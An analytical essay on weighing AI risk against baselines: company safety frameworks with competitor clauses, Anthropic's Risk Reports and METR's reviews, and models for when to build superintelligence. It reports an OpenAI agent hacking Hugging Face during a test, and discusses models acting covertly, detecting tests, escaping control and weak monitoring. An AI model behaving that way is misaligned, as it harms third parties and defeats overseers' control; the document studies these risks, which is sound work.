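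The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers such as plane crashes, but Wiener thinks it worries less than they do about rare catastrophes. If he is right, public pressure won't get governments to address these dangers, and governments have to look for them deliberately.

### What the assessments delivered

None of these three debates produced a reliable figure for net risk. Baum says his asteroid paper is valuable less for its numbers than for its framework and a better understanding of the decision. *Risk–Risk Governance in a Low-Carbon Future* (2022), which covers climate options including geoengineering, similarly offers an inventory of tradeoffs.

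Such lists are useful because people can often block a route to disaster without knowing its exact probability. The danger of sudden termination, for example, is a reason to keep spare equipment, limit how much warming a programme hides, and end it gradually. With long warning, governments can use non-nuclear methods against an asteroid, and they could wait to prepare a nuclear device until astronomers found a threat that left no time for anything else.

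The assessments also help people decide when to stop. The 2014 funding pause halted the most worrying experiments while the government studied them, but officials exempted several projects, including some on MERS, that they thought important for public health. Wiener and colleagues want regular international assessments of geoengineering and an open monitoring system, which could reveal harmful side effects or a country acting alone. These would have to start early, because a government can safely abandon a small trial, but abruptly stopping geoengineering that had masked several degrees of warming for decades would itself be a catastrophe.

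## How AI companies already compare their risks with a baseline

Companies that build advanced AI models face the same difficulty as the consultants who assessed gain-of-function research. They have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate a rate from, so any estimate of a model's total danger is close to a guess. It is easier to judge whether the model makes the world more dangerous than it would otherwise be. Several leading companies now make this comparison in their safety frameworks, which explain what dangers they test for and what safeguards they will use.

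### Marginal and absolute risk

*Absolute risk* is the total amount of risk, and *marginal risk* is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk under some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several baselines. A company can compare its new model with a world without AI, the models available in 2023, its own previous model or a competitor's model. It can also compare the model with people doing the same tasks, though that measures ability more than danger.

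Suppose that after a company releases a new model, the absolute risk of a large biological attack is 50 in 100,000 each year. The table uses invented figures to show how much of that risk the company would attribute to its model under each baseline.

| Baseline | Yearly chance of an attack under the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 in 100,000 | 40 in 100,000 |
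| The models of 2023 | 12 in 100,000 | 38 in 100,000 |
| The company's previous model | 30 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 |
| A competitor's current model | 48 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |

To decide whether to release the model, the company needs to know what would happen if it didn't, so the last row seems the most relevant. But that row is right only if the competitor's model is as dangerous as the company thinks and stays available. A competitor can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. An open-weight model makes a firmer baseline because people download it and run it themselves, so nobody can recall it.

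A baseline fixed at an earlier date has a different use, which is to keep a risk threshold from rising each time somebody releases a better model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for models that could help a well-funded team develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses that threshold if it lets the team do without a world-leading specialist whom the team would have to recruit in a world with only the best models of 2023.

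### Clauses about competitors

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's clause was the most detailed. It appeared in the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework and covers the case where another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then relax its own safeguards against that kind of danger, but only if it:

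- rigorously confirmed that this had happened
- judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledged the change
- kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shared information to support that claim.

The second condition is a net-risk test whose baseline includes a competitor. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it sets a low minimum standard if the other developer has hardly any safeguards.

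Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company relax security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Amazon makes a similar comparison but does not mention other models by name.

Under the rule Meta published in February 2025, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally capable models and a terrorist could build a weapon with either, neither model is critical, because the attack would still be possible without it. This is true even though the two companies together have made the attack possible. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

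They compare this reasoning to the case of someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully claim that better precautions at that mine alone would not have saved the worker. Courts in some countries would still hold all five owners liable.

### Anthropic's move to the risk of the whole field

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, becoming the first company to adopt such a framework. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The only exception concerning competitors was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if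 another company was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that total risk depends on what every developer does, and that if one company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new version turned Anthropic's most demanding safeguards, including protection against theft by the best-resourced governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It did not weaken any safeguard already in use, and Anthropic (2026) later clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

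Williams and Freund point out that the change also reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had nothing similar. It now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the weaker safeguards now stay in place by default. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

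Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must make a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks and, if so, why. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small because other companies' models are just as dangerous.

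Further duties apply if Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution. It must then:

- compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- set out any benefits of keeping its models available or building better ones
- describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

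At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. Anthropic has not defined "a major role", so the people who want to go ahead may also decide whether this extra approval is required.

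The duty to disclose absolute risk improves on OpenAI's clause because a reader who rejects Anthropic's baseline can still see how dangerous the company thinks its models are. The policy is also consistent when no competitor is close enough to provide a baseline, since nearly all the risk is then Anthropic's own. If Anthropic clearly leads with a model that could automate AI research, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.

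### The published determinations

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, lists three main benefits of Anthropic being a leading AI company: it can prioritize especially beneficial uses of AI, show other developers that safer practices are practical, and inform the world about the technology. The first is an ordinary benefit that belongs in a cost-benefit analysis. The other two belong in a net-risk test because they are supposed to make other companies' models less dangerous.

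Rascoff and Revesz's mirror image principle would require equal attention to how a leading company might increase risk elsewhere, for example by making its competitors hurry. The February report has about four pages on the benefits and about one on "acceleration dynamics". Its overall assessment and risk-benefit determination together take up less than a page, which is too short for a worked comparison.

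Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers models up to mid-July. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, two of the four ratings rose but neither went above "low". Anthropic's provisions for a high-risk industry therefore remain largely untested. Nobody can calculate a net effect from a rating like "low" either, so the judgement that the benefits are larger is Anthropic's opinion.

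The August report's case on misalignment has eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from milder kinds. Anthropic lists some ways the case could fail, such as that the models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, or may notice more often that they are being tested. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

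In October 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the internal version also suggested that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public version implied.

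If METR is right, the case depends on the model's limited ability, which is the claim most likely to become outdated. Each new model is more capable than the last, so the rating can be out of date within months, even if Anthropic's safeguards improve.

METR reached a similar verdict on another part of the August report, which covers AI systems that could take over AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

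### Testing the objections

The GovAI brief's first objection is that a company can't easily tell how dangerous a competitor's model is or how well the competitor protects it. The company may overestimate the danger because of an exaggerated press release, or underestimate the safeguards because some are secret. Either mistake makes relaxing the company's own safeguards look safer than it is. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them.

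A disclosure in the August 2026 report strengthens this objection. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had a gap from May 2025 to April 2026. If Anthropic could overlook a gap in its own safeguards for eleven months, it could hardly have confirmed the state of a competitor's safeguards.

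Even with perfect information, relaxing safeguards to match a competitor often increases total risk. How much depends on the type of danger.

*Misuse.* Suppose 100 people want to build a biological weapon and a competitor's unprotected model would help any of them. If all 100 know about that model and are able to use it, a second unprotected model adds little. But if only 40 know about it and are able to use it, a better-known company that drops its safeguards could help the other 60. Attackers might also combine two models that are good at different things. The competitor's model is therefore a fair baseline only when it is well known and easy to use, and the new model adds nothing to what attackers can already do with it.

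Some harms from AI are accidents, as when a model gives bad medical advice or worsens a user's mental illness. Suppose a competitor's model seriously harms one in a million of its 100 million users each year, or 100 people. A company with 400 million users has better safeguards and harms one in ten million, or 40 people. If it lowers its safeguards to the competitor's level, it will harm 400, and the total will rise from 140 to 500. The competitor's worse record doesn't offset this increase, because the two companies have different users.

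Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control. If a second company releases a model with the same risk, the danger could double. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 1.99 per cent. Had the second company kept its own risk to 0.2 per cent, the total would have been about 1.2 per cent, so matching its competitor's risk raises the total by about two-thirds.

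The increase would be smaller if the two models shared a hidden flaw and would fail in the same circumstances, and larger if escaped models helped each other. Either way, a company can't assume that a competitor's risk cancels its own. It would be hard to argue that an increase of two-thirds was not meaningful under OpenAI's clause.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe from AI is one in 1,000, and companies release any model that raises the current total by no more than a tenth. If each release raises it by the full tenth, the risk more than doubles after eight releases and reaches nearly seven in 1,000 after 20, though every release passed the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has called this "risk creep". Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the models of 2023, would show the whole increase.

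A competitor baseline can also weaken over time. When AI companies compare themselves with the least careful developer, one company can loosen the standard for everyone else by dropping its safeguards. The European rail rule, by contrast, tightens as railways get safer.

### Testing the companies' reply

Anthropic argues that holding back alone could be worse than continuing, because a company that paused would lose money, researchers and influence while less careful developers took the lead. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this view against a critic, Nathan Calvin, arguing that a company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange.

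Whether that justifies continuing depends on how much influence the company has. Suppose its own models carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and its competitors' models would together carry a 5 per cent chance if it withdrew. If the risks are independent, the company's presence reduces the total only if it cuts the competitors' risk by about a fifth, to 4 per cent. If its presence instead makes them hurry and raises their risk to 6 per cent, the total is almost 7 per cent.

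Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has influenced others. Williams and Freund report that 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks. But Anthropic published its framework in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the best model, so it didn't need the lead to set an example. Influence can also do harm, and Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

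There is little evidence about pauses. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. Eleven days later, according to the same report, the company said it would slow its work on new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. One of its agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. So a leading developer can slow down without waiting for its competitors to agree. Because the pause covered only parts of one model's development, it is a poor guide to what would happen if a company stopped for a year.

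The reply also supports less than it may seem to, because it is an argument against stopping, while OpenAI's clause is about weakening safeguards. A company can usually keep its safeguards and continue to build models. The two questions become the same only if a safeguard is so expensive that a company that kept it would fall behind the frontier. Amodei cites Anthropic's strong biological safeguards as a costly measure that the company adopted anyway, and he still describes it as a frontier company. This suggests that, at least for some safeguards, a company can be stricter than its competitors and still keep up with them.

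Williams and Freund thought the collective action problem was real. They were unhappy at first that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but came to view the new policy more positively. Anthropic would probably not have kept the commitment, which gave it a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold or to understate how much it was adding to the risk. They preferred that Anthropic admit this openly and back the admission with regular reports. This is a good reason to abandon a promise that nobody expects the company to keep, but it doesn't show whether continuing development reduces the total risk.

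### Who does the calculation

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aircraft manufacturer persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people. In aviation and drug approval, companies supply much of the evidence, but a public agency decides whether it is good enough. In these AI frameworks, the company that wants to take the risk, and profits from taking it, chooses the baseline, estimates both sides of the comparison and judges the result.

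Public agencies also choose convenient baselines, but outsiders can sometimes check their models, as they did with the 2018 fuel economy proposal. AI companies publish much less. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive access to private data, then removed from the published version most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative.

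Anthropic said the deleted information could help other developers advance faster. That may well be true, and if so, publishing a full risk assessment would itself create a countervailing risk. The usual solution is to let independent experts see everything and publish their conclusions, as METR did. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of the evidence behind it. METR acknowledged that much of the deleted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

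The terms of such reviews have varied. For the October review of misalignment, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or delete any part. It deleted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at any time. When a review is required, the Trust must approve the reviewing organisation, which may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

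Neither condition gives the reviewer a say in the baseline. European rules may eventually limit which baselines a company can choose. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company use open-weight models, which anyone can already download, as the baseline for its protection against theft. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a company may use a competitor as the baseline for other safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping an attacker.

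## Building advanced AI against waiting: a worked comparison

The companies' frameworks compare one model or one developer with the rest. A larger question is whether the world should build far more capable AI now, later or never. Such AI might cause a catastrophe, but it might also help people prevent others, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war.

### Three options over a century

Suppose that building advanced AI carries a one-time chance *a* of a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover. Other dangers cause such a catastrophe with probability *b* each year, and AI that works safely cuts this yearly risk to *c*. The chance of getting through *T* years is:

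never build: (1 − b)^T

build now: (1 − a) × (1 − c)^T

Building now therefore reduces total risk if:

a < 1 − [(1 − b) ÷ (1 − c)]^T

With the invented values *b* = 0.1 per cent, *c* = 0.02 per cent and *T* = 100, building carries less total risk than never building if *a* is below about 7.7 per cent. As a rough check, the yearly reduction in background risk, 0.08 percentage points, adds up to 8 percentage points over 100 years. If *a* is 5 per cent, building lowers the total risk over the century from 9.5 to 6.9 per cent.

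That comparison has a missing alternative, as the EPA's case for its 1989 asbestos ban did. People could wait ten years and use the time to make AI safer. If that lowers the one-time risk from *a* to *a′*, the chance of getting through the century is:

wait ten years: (1 − b)^10 × (1 − a′) × (1 − c)^(T − 10)

Waiting beats building now if:

1 − a′ > (1 − a) × [(1 − c) ÷ (1 − b)]^10

With the same values and *a* at 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.95 × 1.008, or about 0.958, so waiting is better if it lowers the risk from AI below about 4.2 per cent. If ten years of research lowered it to 3 per cent, the total risk would be 5.7 per cent, the lowest of the three options.

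The table varies the inputs, all of them still invented.

| Yearly risk without AI (b) | Yearly risk with AI (c) | Years (T) | Building beats never building if a is below | Waiting ten years beats building now if a falls from 5% to below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 100 | 7.7% | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 1,000 | 55% | 4.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.002% | 100 | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.02% | 100 | 38% | 0.3% |
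| 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 | 0% | 5.0% |

Looking further ahead makes building seem much better than never building, but it doesn't affect the choice between building now and waiting, because those two options differ only in the first ten years. The case for hurrying is strong only if the background risk is high and AI would greatly reduce it.

The result also depends on the unit of measurement, as it did for airbags. Building puts most of the danger at the start, while the background risk is spread over the century. With *a* at 5 per cent, the world can expect about 94 years without a catastrophe if it builds now, and about 95 if it never builds. Building is therefore slightly worse when measured in safe years, even though it makes a catastrophe within the century less likely.

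### What published estimates say

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes its background risks from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord estimated the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's future at about one in 1,000 per century, with the same figure for climate change and one in 10,000 for all natural dangers combined. Standing dangers of this kind add up to about 0.003 per cent a year. If AI eliminated them and did nothing else, building it would reduce total risk only if *a* were below 0.3 per cent.

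Ord thought future technologies were far more dangerous. He gave engineered pandemics one chance in 30 this century, unforeseen dangers one in 30, and other human-made dangers one in 50. Together these come to about 8 per cent, or nearly 0.09 per cent a year, close to the invented value of *b*. But these estimates are one philosopher's judgements, and the danger may arrive suddenly with a particular invention.

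For the risk from AI itself, the 2022 paper lists 5 per cent from one survey of experts, 18 per cent from another and 10 per cent from Ord. The limit of 7.7 per cent falls between these estimates, so whether building passes depends on which one is used. The paper also includes a guess that each year of safety research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. In the calculation above, the harm from waiting a year is less than a tenth of that, so waiting would be worthwhile even if the guess were ten times too high.

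No one has measured *c*. The 2022 paper assumes that a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would eliminate all other risks if it shared human goals.

It's easy to double count with these figures. Some of the risk from engineered pandemics may come from people using AI to design pathogens, and that part doesn't belong in the baseline for a world without advanced AI. If it makes up half the pandemic risk, the baseline falls from 8 per cent to about 7. Ord's 10 per cent for AI already assumes that people will work hard to make AI safe, so reducing it further for that work would count the work twice.

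Governments could also lower the background risk directly, for example with better vaccines and arms control. If they halved *b* to 0.05 per cent without advanced AI, the limit on *a* would fall from 7.7 to about 3 per cent, or to about 4 if the same measures also halved *c*. The 2022 paper recommends such work partly because it would make a delay safer.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about extinction, favors moving much sooner. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to surgery for a fatal heart condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. Without the operation, the patient's risk of dying is small on any one day but adds up over time. The operation might kill them at once or give them many more years. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people already die every day without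 superintelligence.

In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it would kill everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

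Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. He assumes that everyone has a yearly death rate m₀ of 2.5 per cent before the launch and m₁ of 0.07 per cent after it. The launch starts with a risk p, which safety research reduces at a continuous rate r. The best wait, in years, is:

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table gives the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

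| Assumption | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to risking the years they have | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

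Very slow progress usually favours an early launch because waiting gains little, and very fast progress favours one because the risk soon becomes small.

A more elaborate version divides the wait into the periods before and after someone builds a system capable of superintelligence. In the first period, researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, they can test the system itself and use it to help with safety research, so Bostrom expects rapid progress for some months and then diminishing returns. He advises reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, the length of the pause depends on test results. Developers launch the system early if it keeps passing and delay it for a long time if it keeps failing, though Bostrom assumes that tests would rarely distinguish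 a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

### Why the two calculations disagree

The background risk in Bostrom's model is mostly ageing, which kills individuals but doesn't end humanity. The model counts only people who are already alive, so it leaves out everyone born later, even if a world without AI would last another million years. Which option is best for people alive today is a legitimate question, but it is different from which option has the lowest total risk of catastrophe.

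The difference can reverse the answer. Suppose the initial risk is 5 per cent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. Under Bostrom's basic timing model, it is best to launch at once. But with the invented background risks above, waiting about 18 years, until the risk from AI has fallen below 1 per cent, minimises the chance of catastrophe. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best for humanity's future if they make extinction less likely.

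His timing model also overstates the harm of a short wait, even to people alive today. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives the right life expectancy, but most deaths come late in life. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. Using that rate in his formula raises the best wait in the first cell of the table from eight months to about eleven years. In practice it would be slightly shorter, because the death rate rises as people age.

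Bostrom counts one-sidedly when he turns to policy. He lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, such as by driving research underground or letting computing power accumulate until a sudden leap becomes possible. He mentions only two possible side benefits, more money for safety work and more serious preparation. Rascoff and Revesz's mirror image principle would require searching as hard for side benefits as for harms. A pause that comes too early might discredit the idea of pausing, as Bostrom fears, but it might also give governments practice at verifying a pause.

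### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Häggström himself cares about future generations, a preference Bostrom's model leaves out. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept the gamble. He thinks most would reject even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Bostrom does allow for risk aversion, but only with a moderate value taken from health economics.

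Häggström's third objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a heart patient chooses the operation and bears the risk, while a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everybody. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick would gain most from an early launch, while the young have time to wait. An early launch would therefore transfer risk from the old to the young.

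Bostrom answers part of this in a note above the forum version of his paper. He advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers, and says he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising extinction risk but left it for later. The paper also concludes that its models don't by themselves support any policy. Häggström had expected this defence and calls it a "deniability clause", because Bostrom chose which question to answer first.

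The caveats show that Bostrom does not confuse the two questions, but people may quote his number without them. "97 per cent" is even easier to separate from its assumptions than the National Research Council's estimate of deaths from lighter cars was.

### Broughel's case against precaution

*Rules for Robots*, Broughel's paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, applies the economics of regulation to AI. Broughel had earlier worked with Viscusi on deaths caused by the cost of regulation. He argues that no option is truly safe, because restricting AI can block inventions that would save lives. The people who die without those inventions are as hard to identify as those who die waiting for a slow drug review. A pause might also hold back careful companies while rogue states or terrorists caught up. He warns that cost-benefit analysis works badly for extinction, since almost any cost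 can seem justified by a small chance of saving humanity.

Broughel compares "prevention", meaning regulation, with "resilience", which relies on markets and the wealth they create. He sets out eight scenarios that differ in whether human-level AI is possible, how dangerous it would be and whether policy could achieve its aim. Resilience is better in four, prevention is better in none, and either could be better in the other four. He concludes that resilience should be the default.

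Counting scenarios can't support that conclusion. In the four scenarios where resilience wins, the AI is impossible or harmless, or the policy can't work, so prevention has nothing to achieve. The count also gives unlikely scenarios the same weight as likely ones. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The scenario in which such AI is impossible now deserves very little weight. If AI is dangerous and a policy could work, Broughel's own table leaves the choice between resilience and prevention open.

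He recommends combining several methods, including cost-benefit analysis and a risk-risk analysis that counts the deaths caused by lower incomes. For a pause in AI development, both analyses would include the economic growth it delays, so adding their results would count that delay twice.

### If somebody else would build it

So far the calculation has assumed that one decision-maker chooses for the whole world. But if one company stops, the only effect may be to change who builds AI. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would forgo the benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on who builds it and how. He is right that *a* is not a constant, since careful and careless development are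 separate options, each with its own risk.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argues that stopping alone is a bad bet for Anthropic if things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when it develops AI quickly, and only 60 per cent when anyone else does.

The risk from stopping would be 40 per cent only if another company were certain to take Anthropic's place. Leaving background risk aside, stopping would be safer if the chance of that were below 50 per cent. The commenter also assumes that Anthropic will get there first if it continues. If it has only an even chance of doing so, continuing carries a 30 per cent risk, and stopping is safer if the chance that others go ahead is below 75 per cent. The comparison therefore depends on how likely other developers are to continue and how much they would slow down with one rival fewer,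 just as the FAA's depended on its guess about how many families would drive.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit forecasting group where Lifland works. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume research only if negotiations failed and China's government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

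### A ten-year delay

In July, the group had set out the deal it wants. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its writers call a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that each side would verify the other's slowdown and companies would disclose everything about their AI except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, said delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence would bring.

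The ten-year wait in the calculation is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI from 5 to below 4.2 per cent. But the world would change during the wait. Bostrom fears that AI just short of superintelligence could spread biological weapons or help start a war. If such systems tripled the background risk to 0.3 per cent a year, the wait would have to bring the risk from AI down to about 2.3 per cent. If they halved the background risk, a drop to 4.7 per cent would be enough.

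People would still benefit from AI during those ten years. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario has economic growth "roughly doubling every year". Treating the slowdown as a world with no new AI would therefore exaggerate what people would lose.

### How long a delay really lasts

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

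Anthropic delayed one training run but continued the rest of its research. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks their model slightly underestimates the effect.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and he proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Because the wait recurs with every model, the total delay can exceed the length of a single wait. The table combines the median estimates from Lifland with the results for superintelligence in Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. All of these estimates come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent evidence.

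| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Even the longer wait falls well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström estimates that the 14-day wait would add at most 84 days if six more generations of models remain before people lose control. He writes that he would normally be grateful for three extra months of life, but that Anthropic could also abandon the project instead of going ahead with or without the wait.

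The effect on *a* is harder to estimate than the number of days. If a year of safety research lowers the risk by one percentage point, a true six-week postponement would lower it by about 0.12 points, and a postponement of two or three days would lower it by less than 0.01. But the risk also depends on what people do with the time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its model from theft, the risk could fall noticeably even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. A postponement of several years would achieve little if nobody used it to make AI safer.

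The effect also depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Amodei has said the delay was a deliberate choice to meet a higher standard of safety. Outsiders can check that only if they can see Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision.
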